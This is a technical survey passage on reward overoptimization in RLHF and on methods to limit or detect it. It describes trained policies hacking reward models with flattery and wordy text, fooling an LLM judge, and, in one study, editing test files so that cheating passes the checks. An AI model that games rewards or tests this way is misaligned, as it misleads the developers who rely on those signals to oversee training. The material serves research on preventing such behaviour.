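Zhai and colleagues build an ensemble using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. The five members share a 7-billion-parameter model and together add only 1.25% as many trained parameters. Members this similar tend to agree too much, so the training loss includes a term that rewards differences between their matrices. Without that term, the ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the policy had drifted by about 50 units of KL divergence, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized policies at 50 to 100 units. With the term, uncertainty rose gradually throughout.

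They keep separate coefficients for KL divergence and uncertainty, and penalise the standard deviation instead of the variance. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward doesn't change when the scores double. In their summarisation task, the penalty eliminated overoptimisation and raised the gold reward while lowering the proxy reward. They warn that it can be too conservative about good responses that are only slightly unusual.

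Another approach needs only one reward model. The last layer of a reward model computes the score from a list of numbers e(x, y), called an embedding, that represents the prompt and response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how well the training data cover that embedding:

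uncertainty = b·√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = ρI + the sum of e·eᵀ over the training responses

Here ρ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, and b sets the overall scale. If ρ = 1 and 99 training responses have the same embedding of length 1, another response with that embedding has uncertainty b/10, while a response whose embedding has the same length but points in a direction that no training response shares has uncertainty b. Computing the inverse of M once in advance means each new response needs little extra computation.

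Zhang and colleagues prove that this quantity, plus a constant, bounds the reward's error with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. A more practical limitation is that M doesn't depend on the labels once the embeddings are fixed, so flipping every label would leave the ranking of responses by uncertainty unchanged. The formula detects unfamiliar responses, but not familiar ones that raters misjudged.

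In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this uncertainty rose as the proxy and gold rewards moved apart during PPO. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly matched in total size, tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries of Reddit posts. Using five such models didn't fix this.

Bayesian reward models estimate a distribution over the reward model's weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the weights of a LoRA reward model after ordinary training. The curve is narrower in directions where changing the weights would worsen the fit to the data more. Each response then gets a mean reward and a variance. To show why the variance is needed, the paper gives an answer from an overoptimized policy that repeats phrases like "ensure compliance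 and ensure quality", which the proxy reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

In best-of-n sampling, penalizing either the variance or the standard deviation improved on a single reward model, and penalizing the variance may have worked slightly better. Combining the method with an ensemble worked even better. But the combined formula averages the members' scores and uses only the variance that each member predicts for its own score. If two members scored a response 10 and −10, each with low variance, the response would receive almost no penalty.

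*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the last layer's weights would have to move before a response crossed its group's average reward. A short distance means the judgment is fragile. The paper also shows that averaging over a Bayesian distribution of last-layer weights leaves the training update unchanged, so the spread has to enter the calculation another way.

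*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varied scores. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of output networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that freeze the language model did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. These tests used fixed comparisons and trained no policies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts an older, less encouraging finding by Gleave and Irving that the uncertainty of their language reward models was only weakly related to error, partly because the ensemble members came from one base model.

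### One worst case for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the reward model overrates all of them at once. Suppose a policy gives two unusual responses equally often, and their embeddings point in exactly opposite directions. Any change to the last layer that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount. Separate penalties lower both scores, even though the policy's average reward isn't uncertain at all.

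Their method therefore looks for the single set of last-layer weights within the uncertainty range that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also subtracts the reward that the same weights give to reference responses, such as good human answers. Errors that affect the policy's responses and the reference responses equally then cancel, much as shared uncertainty does in the regret rule.

Human labelers and GPT-4 together judged the resulting responses. On Reddit summaries, the method beat a per-response penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate by 67% to 30%. On general dialogues, it won by 36.0% to 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

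The reference responses may explain much of this. On summaries, the full method beat a version without reference responses by 74% to 17%, a wider margin than it had over the per-response penalty. On dialogues, it beat that version by only 6 points. The argument about pessimism is sound, but comparing the per-response penalty directly with the version without reference responses would test it better.

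### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

All the estimates so far depend on a roughly correct model of the uncertainty. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the width of its intervals until they contain enough of the held-out outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models that learn from numerical ratings rather than comparisons.

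The reward model predicts several quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 20% or 30% of ratings should fall below. The training loss is asymmetric. For the 90th percentile, it penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction towards the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The predicted median serves as the reward.

The quantiles divide the possible ratings into bands with equal predicted probability. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data. For each held-out response, they find the smallest number of bands at which the narrowest block of neighboring bands contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a 90% target, they take the 900th smallest of these numbers. The interval for a new response is the narrowest block of that many neighboring bands.

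The interval contains a new response's rating with at least 90% probability if the new response and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new response's count is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This holds even if the reward model is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide. But training changes the responses, which undermines exchangeability.

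Even with exchangeability, the 90% coverage is an average over all responses. If one response in a thousand is flattering, the intervals could miss the rating of every flattering response and still meet the target. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the data grow, but only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak. The intervals cover the ratings people recorded, which may differ from the ratings they would give on reflection.

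To test whether narrow intervals identify reliable scores, Pan and colleagues kept the half of each test set with the lowest uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained:

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best other method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 35.7% | 39.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
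| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 56.3% | 63.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 85.0% | 88.1% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The method did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the best alternative was small. The methods also differ in their predictions, so we can't tell from the table whether the lead comes from better scoring or better estimates of uncertainty.

### Weighting a response instead of penalizing it

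Pan and colleagues don't subtract the interval's width from the reward. They use it to shrink a response's influence on a GRPO update. They convert the width into a noise variance N, and estimate the real variation S² within a group of responses by subtracting the average noise from the variance of the scores. Each response's advantage, the number that tells training how strongly to encourage it, is then

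S²/(S² + N) · (score − group average)/S

To turn a 90% interval into a noise variance, their conversion divides the full width by 1.645 and squares the result. Under the bell curve they assume, it should divide half the width, so the variance comes out four times too large and the weighting is stricter than intended.

Their example has four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8, and a wordy one full of buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group average to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the helpful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. If the wordy answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have almost none, the weighting cuts its advantage to about 0.40. But the group average still includes its score of 20, so the helpful answer stays below average, and its advantage falls to −0.23.

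A large enough penalty on the wordy answer's score would have fixed both problems by making the answer's advantage negative and lowering the group average. A weight can shrink an advantage but not reverse it, so the policy would still learn to be wordy, about a quarter as strongly as before. Pan and colleagues use only fixed datasets in their experiments and leave broader tests of the method in policy training to future work.

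## Improving the reward instead of discounting it

Every method so far is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward without correcting them. Some researchers would rather improve the reward itself.

The main argument for improving the reward is that a limit on drift doesn't change what training aims for. In the three-response example, the optimal policy raises the odds of the flattering answer against the good one by a factor of exp(3/β), so training favors flattery at every β. A smaller drift budget only reduces movement in that direction. Correcting the flattering answer's score from 4 to −2, with nothing else changed, raises the average true reward from 0.56 to 0.71 at the drift that β = 1 produced with the faulty score. The developer can also allow more drift, because the average now rises toward 1 as β falls, whereas no β gets it above 0.57 with the faulty score.

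Wang and colleagues agree that repairing the proxy addresses the right problem, but they note that it usually requires extra data, models or training stages. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generators, argues that the reward model fails because it gets no supervision in the regions that optimization creates. If so, the reward model needs labels in the regions the policy is moving into, and a coefficient can't supply them.

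### Recipes without a KL penalty

Developers can sometimes drop the KL penalty, as they have in training for mathematical reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, removed it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Its reward is a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), also an open recipe, combined a rule-based reward with no KL penalty too. Later work has kept the design. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets every KL coefficient to zero, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses *DAPO*'s objective with an exact-match reward.

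This success doesn't carry over directly to learned rewards. *DAPO* uses a rule because reward models tend to get hacked, so its two choices belong together. Unlike a matching rule, a network trained on one policy's responses grades unusual responses less accurately than familiar ones.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that dropping the KL penalty is risky with both reward models and language models as judges. In one of their runs, a small policy learned to fool a judge that had been given the correct answers, and the true reward collapsed. They replace the KL penalty with a regularizer that discourages steep gradients, on the theory that hacked responses sit on sharp peaks of the reward. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but it also has a coefficient to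 set, and they don't show that it avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong.

The KL penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) trained models that read both images and text, and found that removing the penalty improved mathematical reasoning at most training steps but lowered scores on general benchmarks. So even a developer with a perfect reward for one task might want some penalty.

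### Retraining on what the policy now writes

The most direct fix is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and β was only 0.0001.

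In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had drifted by more than about 200 units of KL divergence, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high drift. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so the freshness of the data must have helped as well as the quantity. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every design.

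Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover from overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A developer who retrains therefore has to decide how long each round can safely last, which is much like setting a drift budget.

Retraining a reward model can make it worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots in a way that produces feedback reinforcing the same errors. The paper's remedy penalizes the policy's influence on the next version of the reward model, but the size of that penalty must also be set.

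New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues, in their 2025 work on distribution shift, reuse the old ones. They give each comparison the weight

π(y₁|x)·π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x)·π_ref(y₂|x))

and retrain the reward model on the weighted data. Comparisons of responses that the policy now favors count for more, so the reward model becomes more accurate where the policy is. The method can't learn about responses that the data hardly contain. In the three-response example, only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons would include the flattering answer. At β = 0.5, one of those could get a weight of over 500, and the repair would rest on a couple of labels.

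Partly for this reason, they flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair of responses that has become a million times more probable would then count at most 1.4% more than before. They also move the anchor of the KL penalty to the current policy each time they retrain.

On summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a gold model. A separate test with a single seed suggests where the gain came from:

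| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, moving only the KL anchor | 67.5% |
| full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, and it changes the drift limit but not the reward. The remaining 4.2 points aren't much larger than the variation between seeds, and the weights are so flat that the correction probably doesn't explain much.

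The method also requires choosing how often to retrain the reward model. Retraining after every 100,000 samples worked clearly better than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because PPO uses a second network to predict rewards, which starts afresh with each new reward model and guides the policy poorly until it has learned the new rewards. Constant retraining would make the reward model most accurate, but the policy would learn badly.

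### Patching the exploits one finds

A more targeted approach is to identify what the policy exploits and train the reward model against it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this with a 35-billion-parameter policy that writes a counselor's replies to patients. Optimizing the policy with the original reward model had produced habits such as opening about 60% of replies with "Okay". They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting 20 such behaviors to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model.

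The new reward model was hacked as well, mostly through different behaviors. Its accuracy on test comparisons had risen only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Reply quality, measured by an outside benchmark, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

This discourages fixing a reward once and then trusting it, but it doesn't test the best form of retraining. The preferred response in each new pair had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. No psychologist judged the new pairs, so any flaw that wasn't on the list could pass into the new training data.

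Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and may add to a list one new behavior that the reward seems to encourage wrongly. A second model checks all responses for the listed behaviors, and each one found lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the benchmark score late in training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without them. The best checkpoint without penalties reached 3.69, so stopping early wouldn't have matched this result. The same was true in creative writing, where the late score with penalties was 60.8 and the best score without them was 58.9.

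The 0.5-point penalty and the five-step interval are both adjustable. If the penalty is too small, the behavior still increases the reward, and a long interval gives the behavior time to spread. The method also can't penalize a behavior before the policy shows it.

### Making the reward pessimistic in advance

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to remove overestimates before training the policy. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model r to minimize

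E[r(best of n responses)] − E[r(reference response)] + w·(prediction loss on the comparisons)

The first term lowers the scores of whatever best-of-n sampling currently selects. The last term counteracts this wherever the comparisons support a high score, and w sets how strongly.

In the three-response example with n = 64, best-of-n would select the flattering answer 6% of the time and the good answer nearly all the rest of the time. Training pushes both scores down. But about 48% of the comparisons are between the good answer and the adequate one, while only 0.2% involve flattery, so the data counteract this push far more strongly for the good answer than for the flattering one.

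PET was tested on summaries of Reddit posts with 1-billion-parameter models. The table gives the share of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human ones, with the policy's KL divergence in brackets:

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The top row shows what can happen when a developer applies the reasoning recipes to a learned reward. The bottom row shows that the repair worked, since the policy still wrote good summaries after drifting by 114 units. On summary quality, though, PET was only 0.6 points ahead of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Its advantage was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3% against 91.8%.

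The theory doesn't fully explain the success. The guarantee covers policies that use best-of-n sampling, and best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the policy it samples. The pessimism still worked at a KL divergence of 114, which is an encouraging experimental finding, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

PET replaces β with w and n. In the theory, w grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so pessimism fades as data accumulate, much as a statistical radius shrinks. But the experiments used w = 10, a value taken from earlier work on DPO. If raters consistently prefer flattery, the prediction loss preserves that mistake too.

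### Aiming for the level of human demonstrations

Another way to avoid exploiting a reward is to stop maximizing it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-Optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score human demonstrations with the reward model and train the policy to match those scores. If the demonstration in the three-response example is the good answer, the target score is 1. The adequate answer misses it by 1 and the flattering answer by 3, so the reward model's overestimate of the flattering answer now counts against that answer. On three language tasks, the method performed about as well as carefully tuned baselines.

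The target works like the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues, except that it comes from demonstrations instead of a search against a trusted measure. The developer still sets it by choosing whose writing to use. If the demonstrations are mediocre, the policy loses reward for doing better, and a model that already writes better than the demonstrators would have to get worse to reach the target. Matching the demonstrations' score also doesn't guarantee matching their quality, because a bad response that the reward model happens to score at 1 still hits the target.

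### Errors in automatic checkers

Some distrust is still needed even where a program checks the answer, which is where improving the reward should have the best chance of making it unnecessary. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these rewards are proxies too. A checker that looks only at the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

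*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, and the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. Six of the eight models trained directly on this reward never learned to cheat.

They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before training them on the reward. All of the solutions had passed the tests, but 1.2% had done so by cheating. After both stages, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated in 96% of its answers, while an 8-billion-parameter model from another family hardly cheated. The checker was the same throughout, so the right amount of distrust depends on how prone the policy is to cheating as well as on the reward.

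*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a policy sometimes gives wrong answers that the checker accepts. The checker rewards these as much as correct answers, so training can favor whichever kind is easier to make more common. In a simulation where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness kept improving. With 30% wrong at the start, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell throughout.

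They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompts contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, and the initial fine-tuning deliberately included examples of copying the hint. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

No one could have detected this from the training record, which contains only prompts, answers, verdicts and quantities computed from them. It would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, no method is guaranteed to reduce the accepted errors while preserving the correct answers.

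Their solution is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the errors found to correct each training update. The correction removes any part that would slow the growth in acceptance, so that probability shifts from accepted errors to correct answers. The share of final answers that were correct was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The developer has to choose what share to audit and how strong to make the correction, which must outweigh the checker's push toward errors.

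## Do drift and disagreement track the errors that get exploited?

Most of the methods described so far use drift or disagreement to decide how far to trust the reward, because both take little compute to measure throughout training. This works only if the measure they use rises when the policy starts to exploit an error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality bounds the policy's average error by α times the KL divergence, plus a constant that contains E_ref[exp(h/α)], where h is the error. If the chance of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially fast as t grows, the errors have light tails, and E_ref[exp(h/α)] is finite for a large enough α. If that chance shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, the errors have heavy tails. E_ref[exp(h/α)] is then infinite for every α, so the inequality gives no finite bound on the policy's average error.

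No better proof could rescue the limit, because *Catastrophic Goodhart* constructs policies that break it. Let q be the probability that a response from the reference policy is overrated by more than t. Raise the total probability of all such responses to 1/t, and scale the others down evenly. Each of these responses is overrated by more than t, so together they add about 1 or more to the average error. For large t, the KL divergence is roughly

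(1/t)·log(1/(t·q)), which is less than (1/t)·log(1/q)

Everything now depends on how fast log(1/q) grows. For a bell curve it grows like t²/2, so the divergence grows like t/2. For a power law with q = 1/t³, it is only 3·log t, and dividing by t sends the divergence to zero:

| t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail | KL divergence, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
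| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

Every policy in the table has an average error between 1 and 1.5 higher than the reference policy's. For any c, replacing 1/t with c/t gives an average error of about c or more, and with heavy tails the KL divergence still shrinks to zero. A developer watching the KL divergence would see almost no drift.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* does predict problems when developers hold the KL divergence at a target. A policy that already scores very high can then gain most by making its rare hacks more extreme, while letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip to stay at the target. Bounding the reward prevents this, but it also hides real differences when the true reward has heavy tails, as a trading program's profits do.

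### The tails of real reward models

The same paper tested two open reward models. Scores from Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, roughly followed a bell curve for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, as did a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

An automated search then looked for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama responses. But Llama's log probability for that string was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would drift from Llama by 13.4 units of KL divergence and raise its average score by about 0.02.

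This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but weaker evidence about the exploits that matter in practice, because the search maximized the score regardless of how likely Llama was to write the string. A fluent exploit requires far less drift. Always giving the flattering answer in the three-response example requires 6.9 units, and a response that the model writes once in a million times could easily be absent from 16,000 samples.

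The tests also measured scores rather than errors. If a reward model gives an ordinary score to a disastrous response, its error can be enormous even though its scores are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the combination of light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed errors as unusual, but it is a natural worry wherever a response could do serious harm.

Light tails don't rule out overoptimization either. The paper proves that the true reward rises indefinitely as β falls, without peaking, if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues found a peak, and the explanation offered is that real errors depend on the true reward.

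An example in a footnote shows how little dependence this takes. Suppose the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact, except that it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 whenever the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But the very highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses with lucky noise, so the true reward of the top scorers levels off at 1 however selective the developer is. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because responses at the top of the noisy range need the least luck.)

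Light tails therefore explain why a KL limit can contain the damage, but they don't tell a developer where the true reward will peak.

### Coverage and chi-squared divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the ratio itself is a better guide to whether a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Its average is called the coverage coefficient:

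C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. (Huang and colleagues define it with an extra factor of one half, which changes only the scale.) The policy's average error equals the reference policy's average of the ratio times the error, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[h] ≤ √C · √(E_ref[h²])

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. More comparisons reduce this error, at least where the raters are right. Huang and colleagues prove a version for the difference between two responses' scores, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary.

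In the three-response example the root-mean-square error is 0.19, and the bound is tight:

| Policy | KL divergence | C | Average error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained with β = 1 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| trained with β = 0.5 | 2.68 | 209 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| always flattering | 6.91 | 1,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Between the first two rows, the KL divergence rises about 14-fold and C nearly 100-fold, so a penalty on C grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. A response's probability grows linearly with its score under a chi-squared penalty and exponentially under a KL penalty. If training subtracts 0.2 times the chi-squared divergence from the reward in this example, the best policy gives the good answer 99% of the time and the flattering one 1%, for an average true reward of 0.97. Under any KL penalty, the average is at most 0.57.

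Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the KL penalty fails for lack of data. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two other answers with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither, so the reward model can rank the two in the wrong order. With a KL coefficient of β = 1/(2·log n), the policy then splits its responses evenly between the safe answer and the worthless one. Smaller values of β make this worse, and larger ones limit learning in general. With a chi-squared penalty coefficient of about 1/√n, the worthless answer gets a probability on the order of 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 comparisons.

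The chi-squared penalty also stops most heavy-tailed exploits. Moving a probability of 1/t onto responses that originally had a probability of 1/t³ adds t to C, so the penalty for the trick in the first table grows with t. But the bound needs the errors to have a finite mean square. If the original probability shrinks only like 1/t^1.5, the same move adds just 1/√t, and the exploit works again.

A more practical problem is that C becomes very large for whole responses. It is always at least e^KL, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the winning policy reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of 32.5. C was then at least 10¹⁴, so the bound would allow an average error ten million times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. A developer who took the bound literally would have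 stopped long before the policy reached that reward.

Coverage also measures how rare a response was, not whether the reward model is wrong about it. In the three-response example, if people really valued the rare answer at 4, the same chi-squared penalty would still hold the policy to an average value of 1.03, when it could have reached almost 4.

### Equal drift, unequal harm

Two policies can drift equally far and end up with very different true rewards. In the last example, the policy with the chi-squared penalty has a KL divergence of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.97. A policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.645 has the same divergence, but it gives the flattering answer 17% of the time and has a true reward of 0.30.

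Something similar happened in real training runs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. Instead of a KL penalty, they used an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many responses. The KL divergence grew steadily in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. It failed to beat its starting point at any bonus strength they tried, even with very low learning rates.

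Each setting had only one run, so chance may partly explain why the middle size did worst. But the result should worry anyone who plans to find a KL budget on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which the results of Gao and colleagues had seemed to support.

With an ordinary KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times as high. An entropy bonus rewards the policy more as its responses become less probable, whereas a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which discourages further drift. A KL penalty can therefore help restrain the policy even where KL divergence is a poor measure of harm.

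The speed of drift may be a more useful warning than total drift. The divergence between successive policies kept rising in the runs with an entropy bonus, including some that looked healthy early on, but stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty. Greatly tightening PPO's own limit on each update didn't prevent the rise.

Çağatan and Akgün also report that they could not reproduce Huang and colleagues' results for chi-squared regularization. This failure does not affect the mathematics, but the practical case for the method needs an independent positive result.

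### Outliers in the reward model's representation

KL divergence also counts harmless changes of wording. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures drift inside its reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into a list of numbers. InfoRM is trained to keep the information in a response that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

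They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for responses written before reinforcement learning. The distance of a new response with list s is then

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to how much ordinary responses vary in that direction. A shift of 2 gives a distance of 4 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.5, but a distance of 1 where the standard deviation is 2.

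GPT-4 labeled the responses that showed signs of reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses lay much further out than normal ones. During training, the share of statistically significant outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply. The choice of distance measure mattered, since neither straight-line distance nor cosine distance separated the hacked responses from the rest.

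Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of D from the reward. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy, built on Llama2-7B, to policies trained with the same reward model and a different penalty:

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| no penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

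On helpfulness, the new penalty did much better than the KL penalty but only slightly better than no penalty, so most of its lead over the KL penalty seems to come from the KL penalty restricting the policy too much. On harmlessness, where hacking was more common, the new penalty did clearly better than no penalty, but its lead over the KL penalty was much smaller.

The labels limit what we can conclude from these results. GPT-4 checked for known kinds of hacking: excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. There was no gold reward to check the labels against, so any exploit that GPT-4 also missed would have counted as a normal response.

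The signal also depends on the special training. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably indicate hacking, so a developer can't expect this statistic to work on an existing reward model.

### Support under the training data

BSPO, the method from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, checks whether the reward model's training data could have contained a response. The reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token and learns which tokens tend to follow in the preference data. A response is unsupported if it contains a token to which this prediction gives no probability. (A language model's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice someone has to pick a cutoff.)

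This signal tracked errors. The researchers paired responses from the policy during training with responses from the initial model. On supported responses, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better 75.91% of the time, about as often as on its test set. On unsupported responses, it agreed 58.10% of the time, not far above chance. The number of unsupported tokens also rose sharply when ordinary methods began to overoptimize.

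During training, BSPO gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. With proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold reward kept rising, even past the KL divergences at which it had begun to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty. This is probably because the reward model's accuracy doesn't depend only on KL distance from the reference policy. A KL limit tight enough to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate also excludes many good responses that the data cover.

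The proxy was still wrong on 24% of the supported pairs, and BSPO does not correct those errors. If a fifth of all pairs were unsupported, they would account for only about 30% of the proxy's mistakes. Training may exploit errors on unsupported pairs far more than errors on supported ones, so this count could understate how useful the signal is. But BSPO assumes that the reward model learned the right preferences where it had data. Its developers acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts are also a problem, since the data may not support any response to them. BSPO also did worse than plain GRPO in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so its success may depend on the setup.

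### Errors that an ensemble shares

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble reveals an error only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of the variance in each model's errors comes from a component they all share. Averaging five models then leaves 68% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred leaves about 60%. In both cases, the spread among the models reflects only the 40% they don't share.

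The earlier three-response example worked because the five scores for the flattering answer ranged from 0 to 8. If they were 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the average would still be 4, but the variance would be 0.625 instead of 10. With λ = 0.5, the answer would lose only 0.3 points. λ would have to exceed 4.8 to bring the flattering answer below the good answer's score of 1, and that would also penalize any good response on which the members differed a little.

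*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks still got high scores from every member. According to Hahami and colleagues, the paper also found that the minimum rule can do worse than the mean rule when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score, which can also contain the shared error.

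This is a problem for the cheaper ensembles, which save money by sharing a pretrained model. In the more recent BSPO experiments, four-member ensembles still overoptimized under both the minimum rule and the variance rule. The paper's explanation is that the members can all overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

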